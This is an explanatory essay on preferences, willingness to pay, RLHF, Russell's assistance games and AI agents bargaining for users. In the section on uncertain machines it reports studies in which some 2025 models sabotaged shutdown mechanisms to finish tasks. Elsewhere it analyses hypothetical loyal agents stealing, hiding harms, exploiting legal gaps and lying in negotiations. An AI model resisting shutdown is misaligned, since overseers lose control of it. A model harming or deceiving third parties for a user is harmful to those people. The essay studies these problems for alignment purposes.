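# Preference satisfaction and willingness to pay as targets for AI systems

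## What preferences and willingness to pay measure, and how AI systems are given them as targets

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. In this field, a *target* is the standard used to score a system's actions, either in training or when the system acts. Any system that drafts letters, ranks videos or books flights on someone's behalf has a target, even if nobody wrote it down. Two common targets are how well an action satisfies people's preferences and how much money people would pay for its result. Both come from economics, and they are closely related because money is one way to put many people's preferences on a single scale.

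### Preferences

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation. "I would rather have tea than coffee" expresses a preference, but "I like tea" does not, because it makes no comparison. If a person's ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles, economists can (given a further technical condition) represent it with a *utility function*, which gives higher numbers to higher-ranked options. Real rankings often have gaps. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

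A *stated preference* is one a person reports, as when a subscriber ticks "more documentaries" on a survey. A *revealed preference* is one an observer infers from what the person does, as when the same subscriber watches six cooking contests in a row. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, not mental states. Economists mostly kept the method of inferring preferences from choices without accepting that definition. In its simplest form, the method counts X as at least as good as Y for a person if they chose X from a set of options that included Y. Applying this rule requires knowing what the other options were, which is easy in a laboratory but much harder on a website.

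### Putting preferences in money

Suppose a commuter is standing on a crowded train. The most he would give up for a seat, say $25, is his *willingness to pay*. A passenger who has a seat would stand for no less than $15, and that is her *willingness to accept*. Each figure is the sum that leaves the person exactly indifferent. If *u* is a person's utility and *m* the money she starts with, then

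$$u(\text{seat},\, m - \text{WTP}) = u(\text{standing},\, m)$$

$$u(\text{standing},\, m + \text{WTA}) = u(\text{seat},\, m)$$

The amount a person would pay for something cannot exceed what she has or can borrow, but the amount she would accept to give it up has no such limit. Which amount applies depends on the *entitlement*, the legal starting point that determines who must pay whom. For example, a passenger with a right to her seat can ask for payment to give it up, while a passenger without that right can only offer to pay to keep it.

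If the railway sells the commuter a reserved seat for $10, he gains $15 of *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most he would have paid and what he did pay. If he instead gives the seated passenger $20 for her seat, both are better off in their own judgment. This is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off.

Few public decisions are like that, because a new road or a new tax nearly always hurts somebody. The Pareto standard can't rank such a change against the status quo, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a looser test that still avoided comparing one person's happiness with another's. A *Kaldor-Hicks improvement* is a change from which the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off,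 whether or not they do so. If a conductor gives the passenger's seat to the commuter and nobody pays anybody, the change passes, because the commuter's $25 exceeds the passenger's $15.

That test is Kaldor's. Under Hicks's version, a change passes if the losers could not have paid the winners enough to prevent it. The two tests can disagree because Kaldor's compares the winners' willingness to pay for the change with the compensation the losers would accept for it, while Hicks's compares the losers' willingness to pay to prevent the change with the compensation the winners would accept to forgo it. Cost-benefit analysis, the standard tool for judging public projects, follows the same logic when it adds up willingness to pay across a population. The result is *dollar-weighted welfare*, a total in which a dollar counts the same whoever holds it, unless the analyst applies distributional weights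 that make poorer people's dollars count for more.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on a third party who neither agreed to it nor was compensated for it. For example, a passenger who takes a call on speakerphone imposes an externality on the other passengers in the carriage. Here, a *third party* is anyone an action affects who is neither the user (the person or organisation the AI system acts for) nor a party to the agreement.

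### Does getting what one prefers make life better?

It is easy to slide from "she prefers it" to "it is better for her". Two different claims would justify the step.

The first claim is that a good life consists of satisfied preferences. Fumagalli (2025) defends a version of this claim in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. On such theories, a preference is satisfied when what the person wants is actually the case, whether or not they feel satisfied. For example, if a mother wants her son abroad to be safe and he is, her preference is satisfied even if she never finds out.

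Theorists differ over which preferences count. Some take the *actual* preferences a person happens to have. Others, Fumagalli among them, take *informed* preferences, which a person can form from accurate information and careful judgement. A third group takes *ideal* preferences, the ones she would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. (Informed and ideal preferences are both *idealised preferences*, in that they correct what the person wants now.)

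The second claim is that preferences are good evidence of a person's welfare, whatever welfare consists of. Fumagalli attributes this evidential view to Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, who say it holds only if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what benefits them. But people also choose out of concern for others, a sense of justice or loyalty to a tradition, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that preference can be strongly linked to both welfare and choice. A critical note, *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015), accepts that preferences could be fallible evidence but argues that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough to use this way.

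The choice between these claims affects how a system acting on people's behalf should behave. Suppose a user asks for a herbal remedy without knowing that it reacts badly with her medication. If welfare is the satisfaction of actual preferences, getting her the remedy benefits her, though her other preferences, such as staying out of hospital, may outweigh that benefit. The informed version and the evidential view both allow a system to discount the request, because she is missing a fact. These two views differ on a smoker who knows every risk and still wants to smoke. On the informed version, satisfying his preference is good for him if he would still have it once informed. On the evidential view, he may be judging badly, and a system with better evidence of what is good for him would have some reason to act on that evidence instead.

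### From comparisons to a score

In *preference training*, engineers train a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads a prompt and two answers written by a model, and marks the better one. Engineers collect many of these marks. But each mark records only which answer won, and training requires a numerical score for every answer the model might produce, including answers no one has compared.

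The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Engineers use the formula in reverse, to infer scores from people's choices. If people pick A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, then A leads B by about 1 and B leads C by about the same amount. A therefore leads C by about 2, and the formula predicts that people would pick A over C about 88% of the time, though nobody has compared the two.

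With real data a neural network, the *reward model*, reads a prompt and an answer and outputs *r*. Engineers adjust it until its scores make the recorded marks as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all the comparisons,

$$-\log P(\text{chosen answer beats rejected answer})$$

The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model. A later method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

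Bradley-Terry is the two-option case of a more general model of choice, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls *Boltzmann rationality*. In this model, the probability that a person makes choice *c* is proportional to the exponential of β times the expected utility of *c*, where β is a "rationality parameter".

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

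At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. We cannot estimate β separately from the size of the utilities using the choice data, because doubling one and halving the other leaves the predicted choices exactly the same.

When many people's choices are pooled, a large gap in score between two answers means that people chose the same one nearly every time, but they may not have cared much. An answer that 95 people in 100 prefer slightly gets the same lead as one that 95 in 100 prefer strongly. Willingness to pay does reflect how strongly people feel, but it also reflects how much money they have.

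Developers train AI systems on synthetic preferences generated by language models as well as on human ones, as Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined "values" and relied heavily on "preferences" as a substitute. It also describes researchers replacing human annotators with synthetic data and with models that act as judges, so that the score depends on a model's estimate of what people would prefer.

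### Clicks, purchases and agents with a budget

Recommender systems, which decide what a feed or shop shows next, mostly work from revealed preferences, using data such as clicks and viewing time. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many show users the items they are most likely to engage with, on the presumption that they find those items most rewarding. A related technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function that would explain a person's recorded behaviour.

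A purchase gives different information from a click because the buyer has to spend money. If a shopper buys a lamp for $40, her willingness to pay was at least $40. If she looks at it and leaves, it was probably lower, though she may only have been distracted. A shop can narrow the range by varying its prices. A ranking system whose target is revenue will favour whatever people with money to spend will buy.

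An agent that spends money on a user's behalf receives its target more directly, in words. A user who says "Find me a flight under $600, and I'd pay another $80 to avoid a layover" has stated a willingness to pay, which the agent can use to make trade-offs she didn't spell out. It can choose a $560 nonstop over a $500 one-stop because the extra $60 is less than the $80 she would pay. The agent can score each option by the user's consumer surplus, which is her willingness to pay minus the price. This score leaves out costs to other people unless the user cares about them or someone adds a term for them.

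### Which target, and whose

Even with one user and one agent, "do what the user wants" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six candidate targets. In each example below, a user tells an agent to book her the cheapest flight to Lisbon.

- *Instructions*: the agent does what she tells it to do. It books the cheapest ticket, with a nineteen-hour layover.
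- *Expressed intentions*: the agent does what she means. It books the cheapest ticket that a sane traveller would take.
- *Revealed preferences*: the agent does what her behaviour shows she prefers. She has paid extra for a morning departure on her last five trips, so it books a morning departure.
- *Informed preferences*: the agent does what she would want if she were rational and informed. It avoids an airline that is about to go on strike, which she has not heard about.
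- *Interests*: the agent does what is objectively best for her. It picks the flight that lets her sleep, whatever she thinks about sleep.
- *Values*: the agent does what it morally ought to do, by the lights of the individual or the society. It will not claim a disability on her behalf to get a discount.

Gabriel finds problems with all six but favours the last, in the form of principles that let users direct the system within limits. Willingness to pay is a way of measuring preferences, not a seventh item on the list, and Gabriel clearly distinguishes the moral sense of "value" from the market value of goods.

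The list leaves open whose instructions, preferences or interests count when an action affects more than one person. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the externalities it imposes on others. It has *social alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. By "operator" they mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and they acknowledge that these may be different parties. They usually are different for a commercial assistant, since one company builds it and someone else gives it tasks.

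In their example, a developer named Mark has a recommendation model that maximises engagement on a social network and increases political polarisation in the process. The same software can illustrate two kinds of failure, depending on how Mark reacts. If the polarisation dismays him, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he learns of it and carries on, the system is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

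For social alignment in this sense, Korinek and Balwit want the system to weigh externalities as society would, which does not mean reducing them to zero. A firm's system that takes customers from a rival can count as socially aligned wherever society accepts competition. To make this weighting precise, they use a *social welfare function*, a rule that gives every outcome a single score. One such rule adds up everyone's utility. If each person's utility rises in a straight line with consumption, this rule scores outcomes by total consumption, regardless of who consumes it. Another scores them only by how the worst-off person fares. Because people disagree about a great deal, Korinek and Balwit settle in practice for a partial ranking, and call a system socially aligned if it does not contradict the rankings on which society generally agrees.

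### A party and a tenant

A user who earns $400,000 a year asks an AI agent to arrange a loud party at home, and would pay up to $1,000 for it to go ahead. A tenant next door, who earns $20,000 a year, would hear all of it. The tenant would pay at most $200 to stop the party, but would ask for at least $1,200 to put up with it. The tenant does not use the agent and has not agreed to anything. The example does not specify whether the law gives the user a right to make the noise or the tenant a right to quiet.

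## The view that an AI should serve its user's preferences

On the simplest view, the agent should arrange the party because the user wants it and the agent works for the user. Any complaint is a matter for the tenant, the landlord and the courts. Most people hold some version of this view about their lawyer or travel agent, even though it sounds callous.

People usually know things about their own lives that no outsider knows. A woman who turns down a better-paid job may have a father with dementia two streets away, or may have met the new boss and disliked him. An agent that accepted the job for her because of the salary would make her life worse. She also has to live with the result, which gives her a strong reason to choose well.

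Overriding a user is paternalistic even when an AI agent knows better than she does, and adults mostly let one another make unwise choices, such as taking up smoking or marrying the wrong person. Paternalism is also a greater concern in software, because one developer's idea of a good life could influence decisions in millions of households.

A system that aims at what the user wants is also accountable to her. Her complaint is evidence that the system failed, and she can correct it, switch it off or take her money elsewhere. If the system instead followed somebody's theory of what is good for her, the same complaint would show only that she disagreed with the theory.

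The computer scientist Stuart Russell adds an argument against the main alternative, a machine that does whatever is morally best. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he doubts that there is any objective moral truth. If there were, he argues, it would hold on every planet and for every species, so it might give human benefit almost no weight. He also sees no sense in wanting machines that do what we don't want. This is a good reason to aim at what people want, but it doesn't settle whose preferences a machine should serve.

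A machine that serves preferences can also be paternalistic. In the same interview, Russell imagined one that refuses to tie a person's shoelaces because people prefer, in the long run, to keep their own skills. His host found the image patronising, and Russell agreed that parent and child is the wrong model. But the person asked for help, and the machine acted on a different preference that it attributed to her. The case against paternalism supports this view only if the user has the final say on what her preferences are.

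### Russell's three principles

Russell proposed a design for preference-serving machines in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and restates it in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. It has three principles:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

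In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) takes "what people do" to include choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, and even the artifacts and social structures people have built.

He contrasts this design with what he calls the standard model, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. A capable machine with the fixed objective of fetching coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when off. It also has no reason to check whether fetching coffee was the right objective.

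Russell's lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, use the same errand to explain how a machine that is unsure of everyone's preferences can still act. A request for coffee is evidence that the person values coffee more than the machine would otherwise have guessed. Uncertainty about everything else in the house does no harm as long as the machine leaves everything else alone. This is usually safe, because people acting on their preferences have already arranged the world roughly as they like it.

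Russell's principles refer to human preferences in general, and he does not think a machine should serve only its owner. The mathematics begins with the case of one person on Earth, where serving the owner and serving everyone are the same.

### Paperclips and staples

The mathematical model is the *assistance game*, in which the two players, a human and a robot, receive the same payoff. Only the human knows how the payoff depends on what happens. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible payoff functions and updates it as it watches her. She may act partly to teach the robot, so its presence can affect her behaviour, unlike in inverse reinforcement learning.

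Russell's slides give a small example. A person values paperclips at θ dollars each and staples at 1 − θ dollars each. Her θ is 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 49 cents to her and a staple 51. The robot is not told θ and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

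If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. Suppose she does that while the robot watches. The robot infers that θ is below one half. The remaining values average 0.25, so 90 staples have an expected worth of 90 × 0.75 = $67.50, against $50 for the mixed batch. The robot therefore makes 90 staples. Its inference is sensible, but the result is poor because the staples are worth only $45.90 to her.

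Suppose instead she makes one of each, worth $1.00 in total. A person acting alone would do this only if she were exactly indifferent. When a robot is watching, it takes the same choice as a signal that she is nearly indifferent, so it makes 50 of each.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
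| 1 of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $44.10 | $45.08 |

She gives up two cents on her own move and ends up $4.08 ahead. The robot can work out who would send this signal. Making one of each beats making two staples whenever

$$1 + 50 > 2(1-\theta) + 90(1-\theta)$$

which holds when θ is above about 0.446. By symmetry, it beats making two paperclips when θ is below about 0.554. So a robot that sees one of each can infer that θ lies between those limits. The average of that range is 0.5, and 50 of each is then the robot's best reply. Neither player can do better by changing strategy, so the code holds up even if they never discussed it.

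The person in this game deliberately picked something she liked less. A robot following the simplest revealed-preference rule would take her choice at face value and wrongly conclude that one of each was at least as good for her as two staples. The robot in the game succeeds because it has an accurate model of how she chooses, which is much harder to get for real people than for players in a game.

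### Why an uncertain machine has a reason to ask

The same reasoning gives a machine a motive for checking with its user. Let *U* be the value to the user of something the machine is considering. If it goes ahead, it expects E[*U*]. If it drops the idea, it gets 0. If it asks first, and the user approves only what is good for her, it gets *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise. That can never be worse on average:

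$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

An agent that has found a non-refundable hotel room might think there is a 60% chance that booking it would be worth $50 to the user and a 40% chance that it would leave her $40 worse off. Booking without asking has an expected value of $30 − $16 = $14. Asking first has an expected value of $30, because she would turn down the room in the bad case. Asking is therefore worth $16, and if the time and irritation would be worse for her than losing $16, the agent should just book. An agent that was certain of her preferences would gain nothing by asking. Russell's example is an airline website that asks whether a passenger prefers an aisle or a window seat, which would be unnecessary if the site already had that information.

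The same reasoning applies when a person reaches for the off switch. Her action is evidence that the machine's plan is bad for her, and a machine whose only goal is to satisfy her preferences has no reason to stop her.

All this depends on the user giving good answers, and an agent has less reason to defer to a user it judges to be confused. Suppose the hotel guest answers wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, approving bad bookings and rejecting good ones. Asking her is then worth 30 − 46*e* dollars, and once *e* passes about 35%, the agent does better to book without asking.

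That makes it important not to mistake other things for confusion. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study one such mistake in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In their version of the assistance game, the human tells the robot her preferences between options, and the robot learns her utility from them before deciding whether to act, defer or do nothing. The robot always stays under her supervision if she is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. A standard reward model isn't enough, because it produces only a single best guess for each option.

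Benavoli and colleagues then drop the assumption that the person can rank every pair of options. Someone who can't say whether she would rather lose the pyramids or the panda may still have to click one of two buttons, as annotators generally must in preference training. She might click the panda this month and the pyramids next month. They prove that such a person will look irrational to the robot, although she has made no error. They propose letting preferences be incomplete, so that "I can't compare these" counts as information. An engineer would still have to distinguish a real gap in someone's preferences from inattention when both produce the same reversed clicks.

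These theorems do not describe current products. The same paper cites experiments in which several models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The paper's solution is to give an instruction to shut down absolute priority over every other task, which goes beyond weighing preferences and resembles a rule.

### An assistant loyal to one person

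Russell himself objects that an AI that serves only its user could harm other people. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage at length in a critical review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. In Russell's example, Harriet cares about no one else and owns a robot, Robbie, that attends only to her preferences. Robbie might steal from online bank accounts to enrich her or delay planes for her convenience. Even if someone found a way to prevent outright crimes, Robbie would push into checkout queues whenever it could and find countless other ways to benefit her at other people's expense.

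Better engineering of the assistance game doesn't help in this case. A robot that has learned Harriet's preferences perfectly is better able to rob people for her than one that has learned them badly. Having Robbie ask Harriet first doesn't help either, because she tells him to go ahead. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this is a failure of social alignment despite complete direct alignment.

The problem arises even when owners aren't unusually nasty. As 80,000 Hours points out in its summary of the book, if everyone has a loyal agent, the arrangement favours people who care less about others. Suppose two users want the last table at a restaurant, and one of them would feel bad about outmanoeuvring a stranger. Her agent takes that into account and holds back, so the other user gets the table.

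### Whether law and liability can restrain the user

The usual reply is that society already copes with loyal agents. Lawyers and brokers serve clients who are often selfish, and the courts make people pay for the damage they cause. If Harriet has to pay for any damage Robbie causes, a loyal Robbie will avoid harming other people because doing so would cost her money.

This reply works well when harm reliably leads to payment. Let *B* be the benefit of an act to the user, *H* the damages she would owe, and *p* the chance that she actually has to pay them. A loyal agent that cares only about her money and enjoyment goes ahead when

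$$B > pH$$

Suppose the tenant next door has a legal right to quiet, and a court would set damages at $1,200. If the user were certain to have to pay, the agent would advise against a party worth $1,000 to the user. But it would recommend the party if the chance of having to pay were below five in six, and a tenant who makes $20,000 a year may well not sue.

Worse, the agent partly controls *p*. Russell objects that strict liability, which makes owners pay whether or not they were at fault, gives Robbie a reason to steal undetectably. If victims trace one theft in ten, legislators can restore the original deterrent with tenfold damages, but this also makes each further improvement in concealment worth ten times as much to Harriet.

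For an act that no law covers, *p* is zero and the size of the harm makes no difference. Russell thinks people seldom exploit such gaps, either because they understand the moral principle behind a law or because they aren't clever enough to find the gap. A loyal agent could be clever enough to find the gap without being committed to the principle. If the local ordinance limits average decibels, an agent could choose music with heavy bass that stays within the limit but still passes through the tenant's wall.

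Defenders of the legal reply have a good answer to that example. Courts do not need a separate rule for every trick, because judges can apply the broad standards of nuisance, negligence and fraud to conduct nobody foresaw. I expect these standards to cover many of the new harms that are large and fall on an identifiable victim.

It does much less about small harms spread over many people. Suppose an agent saves its user five minutes with a manoeuvre that delays thirty strangers by a minute each, which is too little for any of them to sue over. If agents did this once a day for a million users, other people would lose 500,000 hours every day. This is the strongest part of Russell's case, since he is worried about conduct that is strictly legal but becomes intolerable at scale. Customers won't correct it by shopping elsewhere, because they are the ones who gain.

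Hanson replies that Russell seems to imagine a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. He argues that if nearly everyone has one, the other robots will watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it, and smart robot servants will cause no more trouble than smart human ones. He has a point, since thirty people who would never sue over a minute might have agents that could file a joint complaint with almost no effort. But this protects only those whose agents are good enough to notice what is happening. The tenant may have a poor agent or none at all, and animals and future generations can't own one.

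### Private consumption

Even if the law does work and nobody's agent cheats anyone, AI that does what people want may not bring much moral improvement. Its main effect would be like making existing people much richer, and people spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. Even in rich countries, households give only a small share of their budgets to charity. This argument is a prediction about behavior, namely that people will mostly use such AI for private consumption.

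That could harm anyone whose welfare depends on consumers' restraint, even if it does not harm the consumers themselves. Many people say they dislike the suffering of farm animals but still buy cheap meat. A similar conflict could arise with future AI systems if some of them could suffer and worked more productively when they did.

One reply is that selfish wants run out. A person a thousand times richer than today's average may have nothing left to buy for herself, and would then spend most of her money on her moral concerns. History gives this only weak support, because people today are far richer than their ancestors and it isn't obvious that they give away a larger share of what they have. Another reply is that people also want help in behaving better. Someone might buy an agent that keeps her to an exercise plan, and voters might together choose systems that restrain everyone's selfishness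 for the sake of their grandchildren.

Russell makes a related reply in his interview, where he says that what people do is different from what they prefer. People burn fossil fuels, but they do not prefer an Earth that is mostly uninhabitable for centuries, and AI systems could help them notice the discrepancy. He also hopes that concern for animals will keep growing, as he thinks it has since the eighteenth century. But he insists that concern counts only if people give something up for it, and asks whether those who want chickens to roam free would be happy to pay $22 for a dozen eggs. An agent doing the shopping would have to decide whether to infer what the user wants from her sympathy for chickens or from the eggs she usually buys. If it bought the expensive eggs against her instructions, it would abandon the deference to users that made this view attractive.

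### How much loyalty

Russell's own solution is for Robbie to take account of other people's preferences as well as Harriet's. But nobody would buy a robot that treated its owner like a stranger, so Robbie must favour her somewhat, perhaps depending on how much she paid.

Hanson objects that any extra weight on Harriet could still lead Robbie to steal for her. If Robbie counts each dollar of Harriet's *w* times and everyone else's once, stealing $100 for her scores 100*w* − 100, which is positive for every *w* above 1. A slight bias might be harmless, because theft also causes its victims fright and inconvenience. But with a weight of 2, Robbie would steal the $100 unless the total harm to others exceeded $200.

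A commenter on the review suggested that making someone worse off than the status quo should count for more than failing to make them better off. Robbie could then favour Harriet when deciding whom to help without being free to rob her neighbours. This fits ordinary morality better than a single weight does, but someone has to define the status quo. In the party case, they would have to decide whether the starting point is the tenant's quiet evening or the user's freedom to make noise.

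Russell also suggests that society may have to compensate Harriet if it wants Robbie to help other people too.

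## The view that willingness to pay should settle conflicts between people

Economists have a way to settle conflicts between Harriet and her neighbours without deciding how much Robbie should favour her. Robbie bargains for Harriet alone, other agents bargain for the neighbours, and whoever would pay more for an outcome gets it. The arrangement as a whole aims at dollar-weighted welfare, even though no single agent has to care about everyone.

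Unlike votes, bids show how much each person would pay for an outcome. Suppose three neighbours would each pay $5 to hear a brass band rehearse and a fourth would pay $300 for silence. The band would win a vote three to one, although the rehearsal is worth only $15 in total to its supporters.

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues in a personal essay, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, that bids also draw on knowledge no official has. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that planners can't gather all the knowledge of particular times and places that is scattered among individuals. A father whose baby naps from two to four can bid for quiet during those hours without having to persuade a council that naps matter.

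Bidders also have to be willing to give something up. Anyone can tell a council that a noise is unbearable, but someone who bids $300 to stop it may have to pay.

The usual complaint about Kaldor-Hicks improvements is that the losers may not be compensated. Hicks replied in 1941 that if a society makes many such choices, nearly everyone will probably be better off. In the train seat example, suppose the conductor always gives the seat to whoever values it more, and a regular traveller is equally likely to be the commuter who gains $25 or the passenger who loses $15. She gains $5 per ride on average. Her chance of being ahead is 83% after ten rides and above 99% after a hundred.

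This works only if people win and lose more or less at random. A pensioner who always boards early, needs the seat and can spare only $15 for it will lose it every time, so after a hundred rides she is $1,500 worse off.

### The Coase theorem

If the winners actually pay the losers, the losers don't have to wait for later decisions to go their way. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people could often arrange such payments themselves, without a tax or a regulator. His main example was a rancher whose cattle eat a neighbouring farmer's crops. He pointed out that the problem is reciprocal, because protecting the crops harms the rancher just as letting the cattle roam harms the farmer.

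Coase's paper had no equations, and other economists turned its argument into the *Coase theorem*. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) describe the theorem's two parts in *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem*. If entitlements are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on an outcome that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no further Pareto improvement is possible. They will also reach the same outcome whoever holds the entitlement.

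The proof is short. Let *A(h)* be the dollar value of *h* hours of party to the host, and *B(h)* the value of those hours to a neighbour, which is negative. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, she can waive it for a payment *T*. The host will agree as long as he does at least as well as he would with no party, so the most she can charge is *A(h) − A(0)*. She ends up with

$$B(h) + T = A(h) + B(h) - A(0)$$

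Nothing she does changes *A(0)*, so she proposes the number of hours that makes *A + B* as large as possible. Now suppose the host has a right to make noise and would otherwise carry on for *h\** hours. The neighbour has to pay him *A(h\*) − A(h)* to stop earlier, which leaves her with

$$A(h) + B(h) - A(h^*)$$

Only the constant differs, so she proposes the same number of hours as before.

The neighbour needs to know *A* to make the right offer, so the proof assumes full information. It also assumes that both sides pursue their own interests competently and that courts enforce the deal. There must be no *wealth effects*, meaning that the money changing hands doesn't alter what anyone would pay, and people must ask no more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. The last condition fails in the party example, where the tenant would pay $200 for the right but ask $1,200 to give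 it up, so whether the party happens can depend on who holds the right at the start.

People bargain well under laboratory conditions close to these. Deryugina and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, who gave some participants the right to choose everyone's payoffs and let the others offer to pay them to choose differently. When everyone knew the payoffs and one person held the right, 89.5% of 114 decisions were Pareto optimal. The rate was much lower when information was limited and two people held the right jointly.

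### Krier's agents

Outside the laboratory, bargaining usually takes too much time and money to be practical. A delivery company won't negotiate over diesel fumes with every household on a route. Krier proposes that AI agents could do this bargaining, roughly as follows.

Each person has an agent that acts as a loyal advocate and learns their trade-offs from conversation and experience. It might learn that its user tolerates loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, or would share a car to work if this added less than ten minutes. Suppose one household has a child with asthma. Its agent sets a high "clean air fee" for diesel trucks entering the street, and a truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route. The driver then either pays the residents or goes around. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price to zero or even pay to clear the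 way. Automated escrow, which holds the money until both sides have done their part, would make small contracts cheap to enforce.

Some decisions affect a whole street at once. If a developer wants to put up an ugly building, the developer's agent has to find a price that every homeowner would accept, and a single owner could hold out for a very large sum. Krier proposes a voluntary *bargaining club*. Each owner privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. If the deal goes through, every owner receives the same price. Krier claims that owners then do best by answering honestly, because an inflated figure might prevent the deal and does not raise the owner's own payment.

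For owners who still name absurd prices, Krier suggests a tax modelled on an idea of the economist Arnold Harberger. An owner who tries to block a development by claiming a home is worth $10 million would regularly have to pay a percentage of that amount. Krier would also require any group that vetoes a project to compensate the people who lose out, such as tenants who would have had lower rents.

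He does not want bids to decide everything. In a separate mode, each person's agent has one vote regardless of wealth, which he considers essential for community values such as neighbourhood character. But a dispute about an ugly building is also about neighbourhood character, and he lets bids settle it. Someone has to choose the mode before the agents can bid or vote, and that choice may determine who wins.

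The law sets the starting entitlements, the courts enforce the contracts, and the state bans catastrophic acts outright. In an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Krier applies the scheme to a noisy party. A city could keep its 11 p.m. curfew as the time when the entitlement switches. A neighbour who wants quiet before then pays the host, and a host who wants noise afterwards pays the neighbour. Krier admits that very cheap negotiation is a big assumption, and he expects noise bargaining to arrive more slowly than automated calendars because local councils would have to adopt it.

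### What becomes cheap

Much of Krier's case concerns *transaction costs*, the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing on terms and making sure the other party keeps to them. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. People settle negotiations partly because they have other things to do, but an agent could hold many negotiations at once and start haggling over a summer rental eighteen months ahead.

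Easier bargaining also creates new problems. When AI lets people write tailored job applications with little effort, employers may receive so many that they struggle to find the right candidate. Each applicant gains by sending more, but every application adds to employers' screening work. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for actions that used to take effort, such as posting. They also expect sellers to invest in making prices harder for agents to compare. They leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

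Bargaining over noise could become congested in the same way. If hosts can collect money for cancelling parties, an agent could announce fifty parties a year that its user never meant to hold. The neighbour's agent would then have to work out which parties were really planned, and the user's agent would have an incentive to make that difficult.

### The $200 charge

Suppose the law allows the user to make noise. The tenant would offer at most $200 to stop a party worth $1,000 to the user, so the user's agent turns down the offer and the party goes ahead without any payment.

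The answer is easy because both figures are known. Real agents would have to rely on what the other side told them, and loyal agents have reasons to lie. If the party were worth only $150 to the user, the user's agent might insist on $250, hoping for a larger payment, and the tenant's agent would walk away from a deal that could have helped both people.

One remedy is to have a neutral program collect a sealed bid from each side. The higher bidder gets its way and pays the amount the other side bid. Economists call this a *pivotal charge*, because a person pays only when her bid changes the outcome, and she pays what the change costs everyone else. Here the user bids $1,000 and the tenant bids $200, so the user gets the party and pays $200.

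Neither side can do better by lying. The user pays $200 whether they bid $1,000 or $5,000, so exaggerating gains them nothing. If the user bid $190, they would lose a party that would have left them $800 ahead after the charge. The tenant could stop the party by bidding $1,100, but would then pay $1,000 for quiet worth $200 to them.

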